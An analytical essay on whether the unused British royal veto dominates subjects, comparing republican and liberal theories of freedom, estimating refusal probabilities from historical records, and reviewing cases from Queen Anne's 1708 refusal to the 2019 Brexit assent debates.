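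Lawyers liked the outcome of the case better than the reasoning, and *Courting Constitutional Danger* (Dodek 2011) collects their complaints. Hogg pointed out that judges who look for a convention have no earlier rulings to guide them and no sworn testimony about the facts. He also thought that answering the question could only influence the political negotiations. The lack of testimony matters particularly for Jennings's question about belief, because nobody cross-examined any prime minister on whether he had felt bound.

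### Whether anyone would honour a refusal

The best argument for the constitutional view is that a monarch's power to refuse a bill depends on officials honouring her refusal. The refusal has an effect only because clerks do not record the bill as an Act, ministers do not enforce it and judges do not apply it. If all of them would treat the bill as law anyway, she has no power to block it. This argument does not depend on anyone's sense of duty.

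This argument accepts the republican premise that domination depends on having the power to interfere, whether or not it is used. If everyone would ignore a monarch's veto, she would have no power to interfere, however much she wanted to, and so would not dominate anyone. The veto would still be in the law books, but using it would have no effect.

This is convincing as a general account of legal power, but people might not ignore a refusal of assent, and the Canadian judges had just said that courts would not ignore one. They had in mind *Gallant v. The King* (1949), a case from Prince Edward Island. A lieutenant-governor, who represents the Crown in a province, had withheld assent from a bill, and the island's court held that the bill was not law. The Supreme Court's judges noted that he had apparently been close to the end of his term. If he had not been, they thought, he might have lost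 his post in a political crisis.

The Hub, a Canadian online publication, describes two other provincial cases. In the 1930s Alberta's lieutenant-governor held back a bill to control what newspapers printed. The provincial government retaliated by cutting off the utilities at his house, which forced him to move into a hotel, but it did not treat the bill as law. The Supreme Court later held that the province had no power to pass it. In 1961 Saskatchewan's lieutenant-governor, Frank Bastedo, reserved a bill that changed several hundred mineral contracts, leaving the decision on assent to the federal government. His advisers had urged him to sign it, but he doubted that it was valid. The federal cabinet eventually overruled him.

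In each case, the people who were furious with the holder still honoured what he had done. They punished him, or waited for someone with legal authority to reverse it. Officials in London might behave differently, but that would take more nerve. To defeat a royal refusal, clerks would have to record a bill as an Act without the assent that the law requires, and judges would have to accept it as one. In Saskatchewan, the federal cabinet had authority over the lieutenant-governor. No one in Britain has that authority over the monarch, so the British would have to find their own way around the refusal, as the Belgians did in 1990 when they declared their king unable to reign.

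Judges could change this by accepting the view in *Law, Convention, Prerogative* (1986), which disputes the sharp line that the Canadian court drew and argues that in a suitable case a convention may limit how an official can lawfully use a legal power. They could then treat an improper refusal as void. Unless they do, the argument from non-recognition fits powers that need other people's active help, such as forming a new government, better than it fits a veto. A convention makes a refusal of assent politically damaging and probably short-lived, but the refusal would still block the bill while it lasted.

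### How much resistance is enough

If the convention constrains a monarch by giving her something to lose, its strength depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose that she would gain 10 from blocking a bill, in whatever units she cares about, but would lose 100 if she met resistance. If she thinks there is a 30% chance of resistance, her expected loss is 30, which is more than she would gain, so she signs. If she puts the chance at 5%, her expected loss is only 5. She would then expect to gain from blocking the bill, so if she still signs, she does so out of goodwill.

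The break-even point is a 10% chance of resistance, which is the gain divided by the loss. It falls to about 9% if resistance would also deprive her of the gain. An observer sees the same signature on either side of that point, so decades of signatures could come from a monarch whom other people restrain or from one who restrains herself.

The two monarchs differ in what would happen if they changed their minds. The test is to imagine that the holder of the power stops caring about the convention and wants the result it forbids, while everyone else stays the same. If she would still hold back, or if other people would stop her, the limit is external. A monarch who no longer respects the convention keeps signing bills when the chance of resistance is 30%, but refuses the bill when it is 5%. The test doesn't depend on how likely she is to change her mind, so a saintly monarch facing a 5% chance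 of resistance fails it even if we are certain that she will sign every bill until she dies.

Whether the threat of resistance deters the holder depends heavily on how much they want the result. If the gain rises from 10 to 40, a 30% chance of resistance is no longer enough. A convention can therefore hold for hundreds of routine bills and fail on the one a monarch cares about most. Bagehot's death warrant is the extreme case. A queen who will be executed if she signs has little to fear from abdication, so the usual threats would not move her. If Bagehot meant that she could not get away with refusing, his claim requires someone who would put the warrant into effect without her.

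Trudeau's case came close to a real trial of the test. He wanted to use a power that Canada's highest court had just ruled lawful, and only a convention stood in his way. Russell, who was explaining the judgment on television that day, heard that the justice minister, Jean Chrétien, was threatening to go ahead because the court had found it legal. After considering the ruling, Trudeau said that he would meet the premiers again, and in November he reached a deal with nine of the ten.

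Russell takes this as a sign that Trudeau felt bound. He may have, but he also still needed the British Parliament to act. A House of Commons committee there had been considering what Parliament should do with a request that lacked the provinces' agreement, and the lawyer William Wade had told it that Parliament was obliged to look into their consent. After a ruling that the request would breach a convention, it was easier to imagine Parliament objecting. If that prospect moved Trudeau, the convention constrained him from outside, but if only his conscience did, a less scrupulous prime minister might have gone ahead.

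The ruling gave no one a new legal power, but the premiers, the British Parliament and the Canadian public all learned from it on the same day what the rule was. That must have made them more likely to resist a breach together.

### The holder's own belief

One of the questions in Jennings's test is whether the actors believed that they were bound. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that a convention will bind an unwilling ruler. If a rule exists only while the people under it believe in it, a ruler who stops believing seems able to dissolve it.

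Quebec was the one province outside the November deal, and its government went to court claiming that convention gave it a veto over changes to its own powers. The amendments came into force on 17 April 1982 while the appeal was pending. That December the same nine judges held unanimously that there was no such convention. Russell criticises them for avoiding the question of whether there was a good reason for such a rule, and for relying only on what the actors believed. No document showed that earlier federal and provincial leaders had felt bound to obtain Quebec's consent. The current leaders had gone ahead without it, which showed that they did not feel bound either, so the act that Quebec complained of became, in effect, evidence that no rule had forbidden it.

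Jennings's wording weakens the objection a little. He asks about the actors in the *precedents*, so one monarch's private doubts would not undo what her predecessors accepted. In another passage, quoted by Forsey, he says that a convention exists if the authority itself "and those connected with it" believe they ought to follow it, and that conventions rest on general acquiescence. A monarch who decided she was free to refuse bills would still face ministers, members of Parliament and courtiers who disagreed. In Quebec's case, nearly all the relevant politicians outside the province had moved together. That is a real weakness of conventions, but statutes share it, since a large enough majority can repeal them.

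A fuller reply is that whether a rule exists is a separate question from whether it restrains anyone. Belief may be part of what makes a practice a convention, but the convention constrains the holder of the power because other people are ready to act on it, and they remain ready when the holder stops believing in it.

Republicans can accept this view. Pettit wrote in 2026 that the law is essential for defining people's basic liberties but "need not be necessary in every case for defending them". Social norms, the desire for esteem, or the prospect of a snub may be "manifestly enough" to keep the powerful from using certain powers. He thinks people can pass his eyeball test without absolute protection from one another. His example is richer people who refrain from interfering with poorer ones. Applying it to a monarch and a parliament extends his argument, but the extension is natural because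 monarchs also care about esteem.

The important word is "manifestly". A norm that would in fact bring a monarch down, but whose strength nobody could see, would neither deter her nor reassure her subjects. The people who uphold it also need to see its strength in one another. Pettit makes a similar point about domination by groups. Hostile customers in a café dominate a newcomer if each of them knows that the others would back him up in telling the newcomer to leave. The same holds for resistance. A clerk or a minister who defies the palace alone may only lose a job, and will be readier to do it if he knows that the rest will join him. (Who would then restrain the clerks and ministers is a further problem.)

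Some conventions make this easier than others. A refusal of assent is unmistakable, because the monarch has either signed or not, and everyone would learn of the breach at once. Forsey describes a much vaguer rule that a governor general must step in if a government carries on for "an extended period" without summoning Parliament. He could not say whether that meant three months or six. People who agree that such a rule exists may still disagree about whether anyone has broken it, and the holder can act while they argue.

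By this standard the rule of assent is clear, and most British politicians would probably say they would uphold it, though none of them has ever had to. Its strength shows in what people write and teach about it. That may be enough to constrain a monarch who reads the rule as they do, but it is less certain to constrain one who thinks an emergency falls outside it. Holders do sometimes read their powers more broadly than the people around them, as John Kerr, Australia's governor-general, did in 1975.

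## The view that the likelihood of use is what matters

If freedom depends on what people can expect to be able to do, a power that its holder will almost certainly never use barely reduces their freedom. The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have defended the most careful version of this view. They take threats, flattery and fear into account, and they agree with republicans that nearly every real slave is unfree. They disagree with republicans about powers like the royal veto, which are extensive in law but very unlikely to be used.

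### How an unused power can still cost something

Carter and Shnayderman (2018) explain in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* that, on the theory, a person's freedom to do something depends on how likely it is that somebody would stop her if she tried, even if nobody has. A 30% chance that a guard would turn her back at a gate takes away more freedom than a 3% chance, even if she never goes near the gate.

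Carter and Kramer also measure freedom by which actions a person can perform together. A slave whose master beats her for answering back can answer back, and she can get through the day without a beating, but she can't do both. The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared a person's liberties to a railway, where the line taken at one junction decides which lines are open further on. A slave who flatters her master keeps some options open, but she gives up every combination of actions in which she doesn't flatter him. She is therefore less free than she would be without a master, even if he never touches her.

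A kind master may also lose his temper, sell his slave or die. Carter and Shnayderman think that a slave could be virtually as free as anyone else only if her master was extremely unlikely to interfere with her whatever she did, to pass her to another owner, or to die without arranging her release. They call this case "mind-bogglingly unrealistic", and it is hard to see why such a reliable master would not free her at once.

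The royal veto comes much closer to meeting these conditions. The monarch cannot sell it, the heir grows up under the same convention, and a refusal is unlikely whatever Parliament passes. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether the two theories of freedom so often agree because they pick out the same thing or different things that usually occur together. The veto suggests that they pick out different things, as does Kramer's example of a giant who could overpower everybody but lives alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer says the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free.

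Kramer still has a practical reason to distrust great powers. He thinks the best way to keep people from using oppressive powers is usually to stop anyone from accumulating them. But this advice is based on what tends to work, so it allows for exceptions.

On this theory, a power can also take much more freedom from some people than from others. Carter and Shnayderman compare the effects of the US Patriot Act, which widened the government's security powers, on two invented residents. Joe is a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota, and Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan studying nuclear physics. Musa loses more freedom because officials are more likely to use the powers on him. Similarly, the veto would take the most freedom from people who want laws that a monarch might particularly dislike, such as a law to abolish the monarchy. The average likelihood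 of a veto across all bills would not show this difference.

### What 318 years without a refusal can prove

On this view, whether the power dominates depends on how small the chance of a refusal is. The obvious evidence is that no monarch refused a bill between 1708 and 2026, and simple arithmetic shows how small a chance this record can rule out.

If the chance of a refusal in any one year is *p*, and the years are independent of one another, the chance of *n* years without a refusal is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

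*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 318 years without a refusal, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.9% on the yearly chance of one. If the chance were any higher, a record that long would remain unbroken less than one time in twenty. At 0.9% a year, the chance of at least one refusal over fifty years is 38%.

These figures are upper bounds, and the record fits a chance of zero even better. Without other evidence, though, it is not enough to show that the fifty-year chance is below 38%. Counting bills instead of years doesn't lower this bound. If Parliament had passed exactly 100 bills every year, there would have been 31,800 signatures, and the bound would fall to about 0.01% per bill. But the next fifty years would then contain 5,000 bills, so the fifty-year bound would again be 38%.

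The calculation also treats every year as an equally good test, but a signature is weak evidence unless the monarch seriously thought of refusing. Suppose, for illustration, that there were only five occasions when a monarch seriously thought of refusing, and that the monarch signed on all five. The upper bound on the chance of refusal would then be about 45% per occasion.

The years are also not independent. Elizabeth II reigned for seventy of them, so one person with one upbringing made all the decisions in that time. Twelve monarchs have come to the throne since the last refusal. If each reign counts as one trial, the bound is about 22% per reign.

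| What counts as a trial | Trials without a refusal | Highest chance per trial at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 318 | 0.9% |
| A reign that began after 1708 | 12 | 22% |
| An occasion when refusal was a serious prospect (assumed number) | 5 | 45% |

The trials also differed from one another. Eighteenth-century monarchs had more influence over ministers and could often stop a bill before it reached them, so they needed the veto less. Refusing a bill would probably harm a monarch more now than it would have then, which suggests that the present risk is lower than the historical average. A future monarch may also face a kind of bill that none of the twelve saw.

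The yearly figure and the figure per occasion are compatible. Five occasions in 318 years is one about every 64 years, and a 45% chance on each comes to about 0.7% a year. A citizen in a quiet year can use the yearly figure, but someone whose bill the monarch is known to detest should use the figure per occasion, and the routine signatures are nearly irrelevant to her.

The difference matters a great deal to the worker who needs a law to protect her from being sacked for her opinions. Suppose her employer would sack her for speaking out 20% of the time without the law and 1% of the time with it, and both Houses have passed the bill. If the chance of a royal refusal is one in a thousand, her risk is about 1.02%, so the veto adds almost nothing to it. If the chance is 45%, her risk is about 9.6%.

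Besides the record, Carter and Kramer can consider the consequences a monarch might face for refusing and the way heirs are brought up. These are good reasons to think the chance of refusal is far below the bounds in the table. But they concern the monarch's character and other people's likely response, and the long disuse adds little to them.

### Two ways for a refusal to be unlikely

A monarch blocks a bill only if she wants to and can enforce her refusal. The chance that she blocks it is therefore the chance that she wants to, multiplied by the chance that she succeeds if she wants to.

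Suppose a placid queen would want to refuse one bill in a thousand and would succeed half the time, while a headstrong queen would want to refuse half of all bills but would succeed only one time in a thousand. Each would block one bill in 2,000. If the bills are otherwise alike, Carter and Kramer should say that the two queens reduce their subjects' freedom by the same amount.

Republicans look only at the chance that interference would succeed if attempted. In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), Lovett and Pettit reject the charge that their theory neglects probability. They want protection that makes interference as unlikely as possible *if the powerful party wants to interfere*, however unlikely it is to want to. Protection works 999 times in 1,000 for the headstrong queen's subjects, but half the time for the placid queen's subjects, who otherwise depend on her staying placid.

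Both sides therefore use probabilities, but of different things. A liberal (in this debate, someone who defines freedom as the absence of interference) can reply that the figure of one in a thousand already includes the chance that the placid queen will change her mind. If the figure is right, her subjects have no more to fear than the other queen's. That seems correct, so the republican must object to something about her subjects' position other than the risk of losing a law.

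A more practical reason to prefer the headstrong queen's kingdom is that we are bad at estimating what a person will want in twenty years' time, and one person can change her mind overnight. Obstacles that depend on many ministers, clerks and judges usually take longer to disappear. A liberal can for this reason distrust a low estimate of the likelihood of use when it depends on one person's character, without agreeing that the placid queen's subjects are less free if the estimate is sound.

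In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) suspects that the argument about individual power-holders may only ever be about wording. The person subject to the power sounds unfree if we say "She will not interfere, but she could" and free if we say "She could interfere, but she will not", though both sentences describe the same facts. He thinks a different argument can settle the matter.

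### If possible interference is enough, who is free?

Many people come to the liberal view because they suspect that the republican one makes everybody unfree. Kolodny raised this worry about strangers who might band together, and Pettit replied that interference must be possible *for* an existing agent, not just possible if such an agent appears. Carter and Shnayderman therefore choose an agent who already exists. Mark's wife has a kitchen knife and could stab him as he falls asleep, without an accomplice or new equipment. If this ability is enough to make him unfree, Mark is as unfree as a slave. He is also as unfree as a man whose wife is about to stab him, since he has no freedom left for her to take away.

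The example is aimed at a theory by Christian List and Laura Valentini, who count any sufficiently possible constraint as a loss of freedom, whether or not it is arbitrary. Pettit can avoid the objection because his earlier work says that a dominator must be able to interfere with impunity, and Mark's wife would face prison.

This reply makes the royal veto harder to classify. Carter and Shnayderman take Pettit to mean that someone acts with impunity only if there is no possibility of punishment. A monarch who might lose the throne would then lack impunity, and her veto would dominate nobody. But if someone has impunity whenever she would in fact go unpunished, every criminal the police would fail to catch dominates his victims. The sensible reading is between these two: a power holder lacks impunity if punishment is likely and severe enough. On that reading, the republican also has to estimate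 how likely people are to punish a monarch who refuses a bill.

Simpson turns from individuals to groups and imagines a slave with three masters. No master can interfere alone, but any two can together. Suppose one master is eager to interfere and the other two are kind. The slave plainly depends on the two kind masters, because if either had a change of heart, there would be two masters willing to interfere. Now suppose all three are kind. Two of them would have to change, but the slave still has reason to stay on good terms with them all, and only their own goodwill restrains them. Simpson thinks that if goodwill is not enough in the first case, it can't be enough in the second.

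He gives the example of a Dalit, a member of the group that India's caste system ranks lowest, drawing water from a village well. Within living memory, upper-caste villagers would have lynched him for it. Every villager now rejects caste, and he draws water without thinking about the danger. If only an external check can make him free, he is still unfree, because only his neighbours' beliefs have changed.

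A republican might answer that no single villager has power over him. Simpson takes from Kolodny a test that supports this answer. Someone has the power to interfere if the interference would happen once she wanted it and everyone else's wishes stayed the same. By this test, none of the three masters has that power when all of them are kind.

But republicans also say that the state does not dominate its citizens because they are ready to resist it, and citizens can only overthrow a government together. Simpson compares them to bathers who can form a chain to reach a drowning swimmer whom none of them could reach alone. He argues that if people can have power together in this way, a large enough group can also ruin any one of its neighbours, and so dominates each of them, while if they can't, nobody controls the state and it dominates every citizen.

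The argument seriously threatens republican theory, but it doesn't show that the royal veto is harmless. The monarch passes Kolodny's test alone, because judges and clerks would probably honour a refusal. At most, the argument shows that if the veto makes people unfree, a great many other things do too.

### When a crowd has a power

Lovett and Pettit reply that a group of people does not always have the power to do something just because its members could do it if they worked together. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could attack her successfully, though none could do it alone. Even if two of them want to, they can't do it together until each knows that the other wants to and they have an obvious plan, such as where to meet. Finding a partner is dangerous, because in a healthy society most people would be horrified by the suggestion.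 Lovett and Pettit call a group that already has this shared knowledge and a plan a "capable" team. They say that only a capable team, or one already acting together, dominates.

The reply also argues that citizens can have the power to resist a government without having the power to persecute a neighbour. They may know that many others would join a protest against a government that broke the constitution, and they may have organisations ready to lead it. But the same citizens would turn on anyone who proposed attacking a random member of the public.

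This works well for strangers in a park, but less well for the three masters, who know one another and could agree on a plan in a single conversation. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave may have good reason to fear them before that conversation. They say the masters do not yet dominate him, and that he is responding to the *probability* that they will become able to interfere. But then a power that doesn't yet exist can justify as much caution as the kind master's slave feels. It seems odd to say that these masters do not dominate the slave, while a monarch who will never refuse a bill dominates a whole country. A republican can say that domination is only one of the things worth fearing, but the slave would surely prefer to live under the monarch.

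The reply also relies more on goodwill than it first seems to. Would-be attackers find it hard to recruit each other because most of their neighbours are decent. That decency is an external obstacle to the attackers, as the reply requires, but it also means that the jogger's safety depends on what other people are willing to do.

Simpson concludes that any workable idea of freedom must let people rely to some extent on one another's civic virtue. If he is right, a constitution cannot remove the need for trust entirely, but it can reduce how much people have to trust a monarch.

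Lovett and Pettit's two conditions also apply to the people who are supposed to restrain a monarch. Refusing assent is so plain a breach that ministers and members of Parliament would quickly have the shared knowledge, but it is less clear that they have a plan. Lovett and Pettit think that memories of successful resistance provide "blueprints" for the next time. After three centuries of assent, nobody in Britain remembers resisting a royal veto, and the convention's defenders have had no practice.

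### Whether law does better than goodwill

If people are safe from one another partly because of goodwill, what does the law add? In *Domination and Enforcement*, Daniel Guillery discusses Pettit's claim that even a society of morally good people would need a state to be free. Pettit imagines such a society, in which the rich and strong always leave others alone. He says the others would still depend on the goodwill of the strong, and that a state could end this dependence by enforcing the law.

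Guillery points out that the state is then the strongest agent of all. Courts, elections and the division of powers make it unlikely that its officials will agree to persecute someone, but if enough of them did agree, they could do it. The victim could stop them only if many other citizens resisted on her behalf. She can't make them do so, and therefore depends on them. In the good stateless society, other people would also come to her aid, so the state gives her no control over the powerful that she would otherwise lack.

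This is a comparison with morally perfect people, so its lesson for actual people is limited. Guillery does not want to dismantle the state, and accepts that actual people may need one. An Act of Parliament may also still protect people better than a king's kindness. A statute abolishing the veto would depend on the wills of judges and officials, who would have to keep treating the veto as gone, but not on the will of the person it was meant to restrain.

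Protection also works better when it depends on many people who decide separately. Suppose ten officials would all have to give way before a monarch could defy the law, and each has a 50% chance of giving way. The chance that all ten do is about one in a thousand if they decide independently, but 50% if nine of them copy the tenth. The law is better than a single person's goodwill to the extent that it makes defiance depend on independent decisions, but this advantage consists in making abuse less likely, which Carter and Kramer can accept without changing their theory. Guillery himself observes that constitutional checks seem to improve our position even when they only make abuse less likely, which suggests that non-domination is not all we care about.

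He suggests that republicans could keep the core of their view by holding that domination is troubling only when it is unequal. Mark could stab his wife as easily as she could stab him, and each of a hundred neighbours is equally exposed to the other ninety-nine, so no one in either case ranks below the others. This would answer Simpson without denying that crowds have power. The royal veto would still be troubling because no subject has a matching power over the monarch, though the complaint would then be as much about rank as about power.

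### The wrong of being ranked as an inferior

In a 2023 book that Pettit discusses at length, Kolodny argues that the whole complaint about the slave's position is that she stands below another person in a hierarchy. He calls this subordination. One person may be subordinate to another because the other has power over her or has more power over third parties than she has, or because other people show her less respect and courtesy for no good reason.

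As Pettit explains the theory, a difference in power or standing becomes subordination only when it shows in how people treat each other. The stronger person must use the power or welcome the difference, or the weaker person must submit by showing fear or gratitude at being spared. The stronger person can therefore temper the subordination, and perhaps end it, by neither using the power nor approving of the inequality, if the weaker one does not submit. In an earlier article, Kolodny thought it enough for the powerful to be "resolutely disposed to refrain". Lovett and Pettit answer that such a disposition may deal with hierarchy but leaves domination unchanged.

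The kind master is also open to criticism on this account. He may never give an order, but he keeps a person as property when he could free her, and it is hard to see this as anything but approval of the arrangement.

A ceremonial monarch can do much better, at least with respect to the veto, which she never uses. If she says openly that she must sign whatever Parliament passes, she is not claiming a right to overrule anyone. Ministers do not write the submissive-sounding request for her signature, "if you shall so please", out of fear that she will refuse, and members of Parliament don't thank her for each new Act. As long as this remains true, the unused veto subordinates hardly anybody.

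The rest of the monarchy is more of a problem, because people bow to the monarch and use special titles on account of the family the monarch was born into. The monarch accepts this difference in standing in public every week, and abolishing the veto would not change it. Someone who shares Kolodny's concern with rank may therefore object more to the bowing than to the veto, while a strict republican would object more to the veto. Carter and Kramer would ask whether the bowing or the veto was likely to stop anyone from doing anything.

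Kolodny also limits who can complain of subordination, which holds only between individuals who have a real relationship with each other. Parliament is not an individual, so the monarch cannot subordinate it, though she might subordinate a prime minister who meets her regularly. Most Britons never deal with the monarch. If that means they have no relationship with her, they cannot be her subordinates. Kolodny's account therefore leaves out the complaint that a whole people lacks control over its laws, which was the republicans' best argument against the veto.

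Because subordination depends on behaviour, it can also return without any change in the law. Suppose a king hinted in private that he might not sign a bill, treating the veto as a power he was entitled to use. A prime minister who ignored the hint would be refusing to submit, but one who quietly rewrote the bill to please the king would be submitting. Parliament could then no longer both pass the bill it wanted and keep the king's cooperation. The king would sign the new version, so the record would still show no refusals of assent.

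## Royal assent in Britain from 1708 to the Brexit bills of 2019

There have been only a handful of occasions since 1708 when anyone seriously wanted royal assent to a British bill refused. On some of them the monarch wanted to refuse, and in 2019 the pressure came from people who thought the government should ask for a refusal. Even the last actual refusal, in 1708, was made on ministers' advice.

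### The Scottish militia bill

England and Scotland united in 1707, and early the next year Parliament passed a bill to set up a militia, a part-time force of local men, in Scotland. Before Queen Anne could sign it, France prepared a fleet to land James Francis Edward Stuart, the Catholic son of the deposed James II, on the Scottish coast. Cavendish, in *The Old Pretender Sails for Scotland*, puts the force at about 4,000 troops, though other estimates reach 6,000. The prince caught measles, which delayed the fleet's departure until early March.

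The journal of the House of Lords records that the Earl of Sunderland brought the Lords papers about the invasion on 4 March, and that two days later the Queen promised both Houses "a very particular Regard to the Advice" they gave her. On 11 March she refused assent to the militia bill. Her ministers had changed their minds at the last moment because they feared that armed Scots might side with the invaders.

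Parliament does not seem to have minded the refusal. The next day the House of Lords approved an address thanking Queen Anne for sharing what she knew of the Pretender's plans. The address was about the invasion, but its tone would probably have been different if the peers had thought that she had just violated their rights. That November a speech on her behalf, printed in British History Online's *Second Parliament of Great Britain*, recommended settling the militia "on the same Foot throughout the united Kingdom", so her government evidently had no lasting objection to a Scottish militia.

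The case is therefore a poor example of a monarch defying her government, since she did what it advised. Evans, in *Braking the law*, a summary of his report for the Constitution Unit at University College London, doubts that she was really defying Parliament either. (Some writers date the refusal to 1707, because the English year then began on 25 March.)

William III, by contrast, had used the veto to block bills he disliked. Between 1692 and 1696 he refused five public bills about the distribution of power. They dealt with the tenure of judges, the Crown's claim to mines containing gold or silver, the frequency of elections, members of Parliament who took jobs from the Crown, and the property members had to own. Most of his refusals only delayed the changes. In December 1694 he signed a bill requiring regular elections, less than two years after refusing one, and judges gained secure tenure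 under the Act of Settlement of 1701.

In January 1694, after William rejected the bill on Crown jobs, the Commons resolved that whoever had advised him was an enemy of the Crown and the kingdom. Members could not punish the King, so they threatened his advisers. Later monarchs had less need of the veto because their ministers could usually manage a majority in the Commons and stop a bill there. The veto thus fell out of use partly because it had become unnecessary, some time before anyone could have said that a convention forbade it.

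### Kings who wanted to refuse

George III believed that admitting Catholics to Parliament would break his coronation oath to protect the Church of England. When William Pitt's government proposed it in 1801, the King made his objection known, and Pitt resigned. No bill reached the King, so the record of assents does not show his opposition.

His son George IV had the same objection in 1829, when the Duke of Wellington's government decided it had to give way to Catholic demands or risk civil war in Ireland. In March the King withdrew his agreement and the ministers resigned. He could find nobody to replace them, took them back the same evening, and signed the bill in April. This is about the best evidence in the British record of an external constraint, since the King still opposed the bill but signed it because he needed a government and every available government insisted on it.

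George V was the last monarch known to have seriously considered refusing assent to a British bill. In 1912 H. H. Asquith's Liberal government introduced a bill to give Ireland its own parliament within the United Kingdom, a policy known as Home Rule. Conservatives and Unionists opposed it, and Protestants in Ulster raised a private army to resist it. Until 1911 the House of Lords could have blocked such a bill, but under the Parliament Act of that year it could only delay it for about two years. Opponents of Home Rule began to argue that the King was the only remaining check.

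At a palace dinner in May 1912, Andrew Bonar Law, the Conservative leader, told George V that unless the government resigned, the King would have to accept the Irish Home Rule bill or dismiss his ministers and find others who would support a veto. Law said that half the King's subjects would think he had acted against them either way. Arthur Balfour, Law's predecessor as leader, argued that a prerogative "cannot become obsolete merely because it is rarely used" (quoted in Evans).

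Asquith answered in a memorandum to the King in September 1913. He pointed out that no monarch had refused a bill since Queen Anne, and argued that one who acted against ministers' advice would drag the Crown into party conflict. The King still pressed him to hold an election before the bill became law. In February 1914 he warned Asquith that, although he had no present intention of refusing assent, he would do what he judged best for his people when the time came. He had decided to refuse only if he had convincing proof that doing so would avert a national disaster.

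George V signed the Home Rule bill on 18 September 1914, six weeks after Britain entered the First World War. Parliament had already passed another bill suspending Home Rule, so a refusal would have divided the country in wartime to stop an Act that would have no immediate effect. According to Craig, in *Could the Government Advise the Queen to Refuse Royal Assent*, the king "very nearly withheld his assent" and ministers' advice dissuaded him. The war must have made that advice much easier to take. We can't know what he would have done without the war, with two armed camps in Ireland and the Act about to take effect.

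Home Rule counts against the idea that two centuries of disuse had settled whether the monarch could refuse assent. Under Jennings's test, a convention requires that the people concerned thought themselves bound, and in 1914 the King thought he had a choice. Home Rule also shows how rarely refusal was a real possibility when a monarch signed a bill. The previous section assumed five such occasions, but if only those of 1829 and 1914 count, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 78% on the chance of refusal each time.

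### The Brexit bills

In 2019 nobody suggested that Elizabeth II herself wanted to refuse assent to any bill. The United Kingdom had voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, and the law fixed its departure for 29 March 2019, with or without agreed terms. In January the Commons rejected the terms that Theresa May's government had negotiated, by a majority of 230. The next day it voted by 325 to 306 against a motion of no confidence in the government, so May stayed in office although she had lost control of her main policy.

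Members who feared leaving without a deal began drafting bills that would force Theresa May to ask for more time. Such bills normally fail because Standing Order 14 of the Commons gives government business priority. But the House can suspend its own orders, and it did so on 25 March. A bill promoted by the Labour member Yvette Cooper and the Conservative Oliver Letwin then passed both Houses against the government's wishes.

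Lawyers had been arguing since January about what ministers might do if this happened. Sir Stephen Laws, a former head of the office that drafts government bills, discussed on BBC radio whether ministers could advise the Queen to refuse assent. Mark Elliott, professor of public law at Cambridge, took him to be endorsing the idea and attacked it in *Can the Government veto legislation*, on the blog Public Law for Everyone. Laws protested that he had only been warning of a risk. His paper for the think tank Policy Exchange did call the prospect "unthinkably awful", but it also said that the right royal response was "not straightforward", whereas Elliott thought it was entirely clear.

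At the end of March Laws returned to the subject in *Endangering Constitutional Government*, written with the Oxford lawyer Richard Ekins. They wrote that if the Speaker let members break the rules of the House to pass a bill, the government "might plausibly decide" to advise against assent. When critics read this as a recommendation, Ekins replied for the Judicial Power Project, which he led, that he and Laws had called the advice arguable and had taken no settled view on whether the Queen would have to follow it.

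In January 2019 Robert Craig, then a doctoral researcher at Durham, concluded that the Queen probably must follow ministers' advice to refuse assent. On 1 April John Finnis, an emeritus professor of law at Oxford, argued in the Daily Telegraph that it would be "proper and appropriate" for ministers to give that advice. He also proposed ending the parliamentary session so that no bill could pass. Elliott called both of Finnis's ideas astonishing in *Brexit, the Executive and Parliament* (2019), published on Public Law for Everyone.

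Two days after Finnis's article, twenty-one lawyers and constitutional scholars, including Elliott and Thomas Poole of the London School of Economics, published a letter in The Times. They wrote that once a bill had passed both Houses, the Queen's role was "purely ceremonial", and that any advice to refuse assent would be unconstitutional.

The Cooper–Letwin bill completed its passage on 8 April and received assent that night, with what Elliott called "remarkable speed" in *Royal Assent and constitutional principle* (2019), on Public Law for Everyone. In September, after Boris Johnson had become prime minister, the Commons passed a similar bill. It was named after the members Hilary Benn and Alistair Burt, and it required Johnson, who called it the "Surrender Act", to seek a further delay in certain circumstances. Detmold (2019), in *The Proper Denial of Royal Assent*, defended refusing assent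 on the ground that sovereignty belongs to Parliament as a whole and not to the legislature alone. The bill received assent on 9 September.

Neither government is publicly known to have advised a refusal, so we do not know what the Queen would have done. Twomey (2020), in *The Reserve Powers in Times of Political Crisis*, suggests that someone may have quietly warned ministers against it. She cites the Australian prime minister Malcolm Turnbull, who later revealed that the governor-general had told him not to expect agreement if he asked to prorogue Parliament while his government lacked a majority. Such warnings rarely become public. If someone gave one in London, that person was responsible for the smooth assent to both bills. Otherwise, ministers may have held back out of prudence or principle.

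### Two conventions in collision

By convention, the monarch assents to every bill that both Houses have passed and does what ministers advise. These conventions normally cannot conflict, because a government with a majority can defeat any bill it dislikes. In 2019, however, both Houses passed Brexit bills that the government opposed, and the conventions would have conflicted if ministers had advised the monarch to refuse assent.

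Elliott answered that the rule about advice does not apply to assent. He argued that the rule exists because an unelected person should not decide how to use legal powers, and ministers, who depend on an elected House, are the next best judges. When the elected House has decided, there is nothing left to advise on. Poole reached the same result. As Ekins reports his argument, the duty to assent would prevail even if the two conventions did clash, because it upholds the supremacy that Parliament secured in 1688.

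Craig began with accountability. Ministers answer to the Commons for what the monarch does, so if the Queen followed their advice, critics could attack them rather than her. If she rejected it, nobody could be held to account for her decision. The constitutional lawyer Rodney Brazier made the related point in The Times that a Queen who overruled her ministers would seem to be taking sides in a furious political argument. Phillipson and Elliott (2019), in *Letter to the Times*, replied that this was exactly why ministers must never give the advice.

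Their reply is a good account of how ministers ought to behave, but it leaves out what protects the Queen once ministers have behaved badly. A rule that works only if ministers respect it does little to constrain them.

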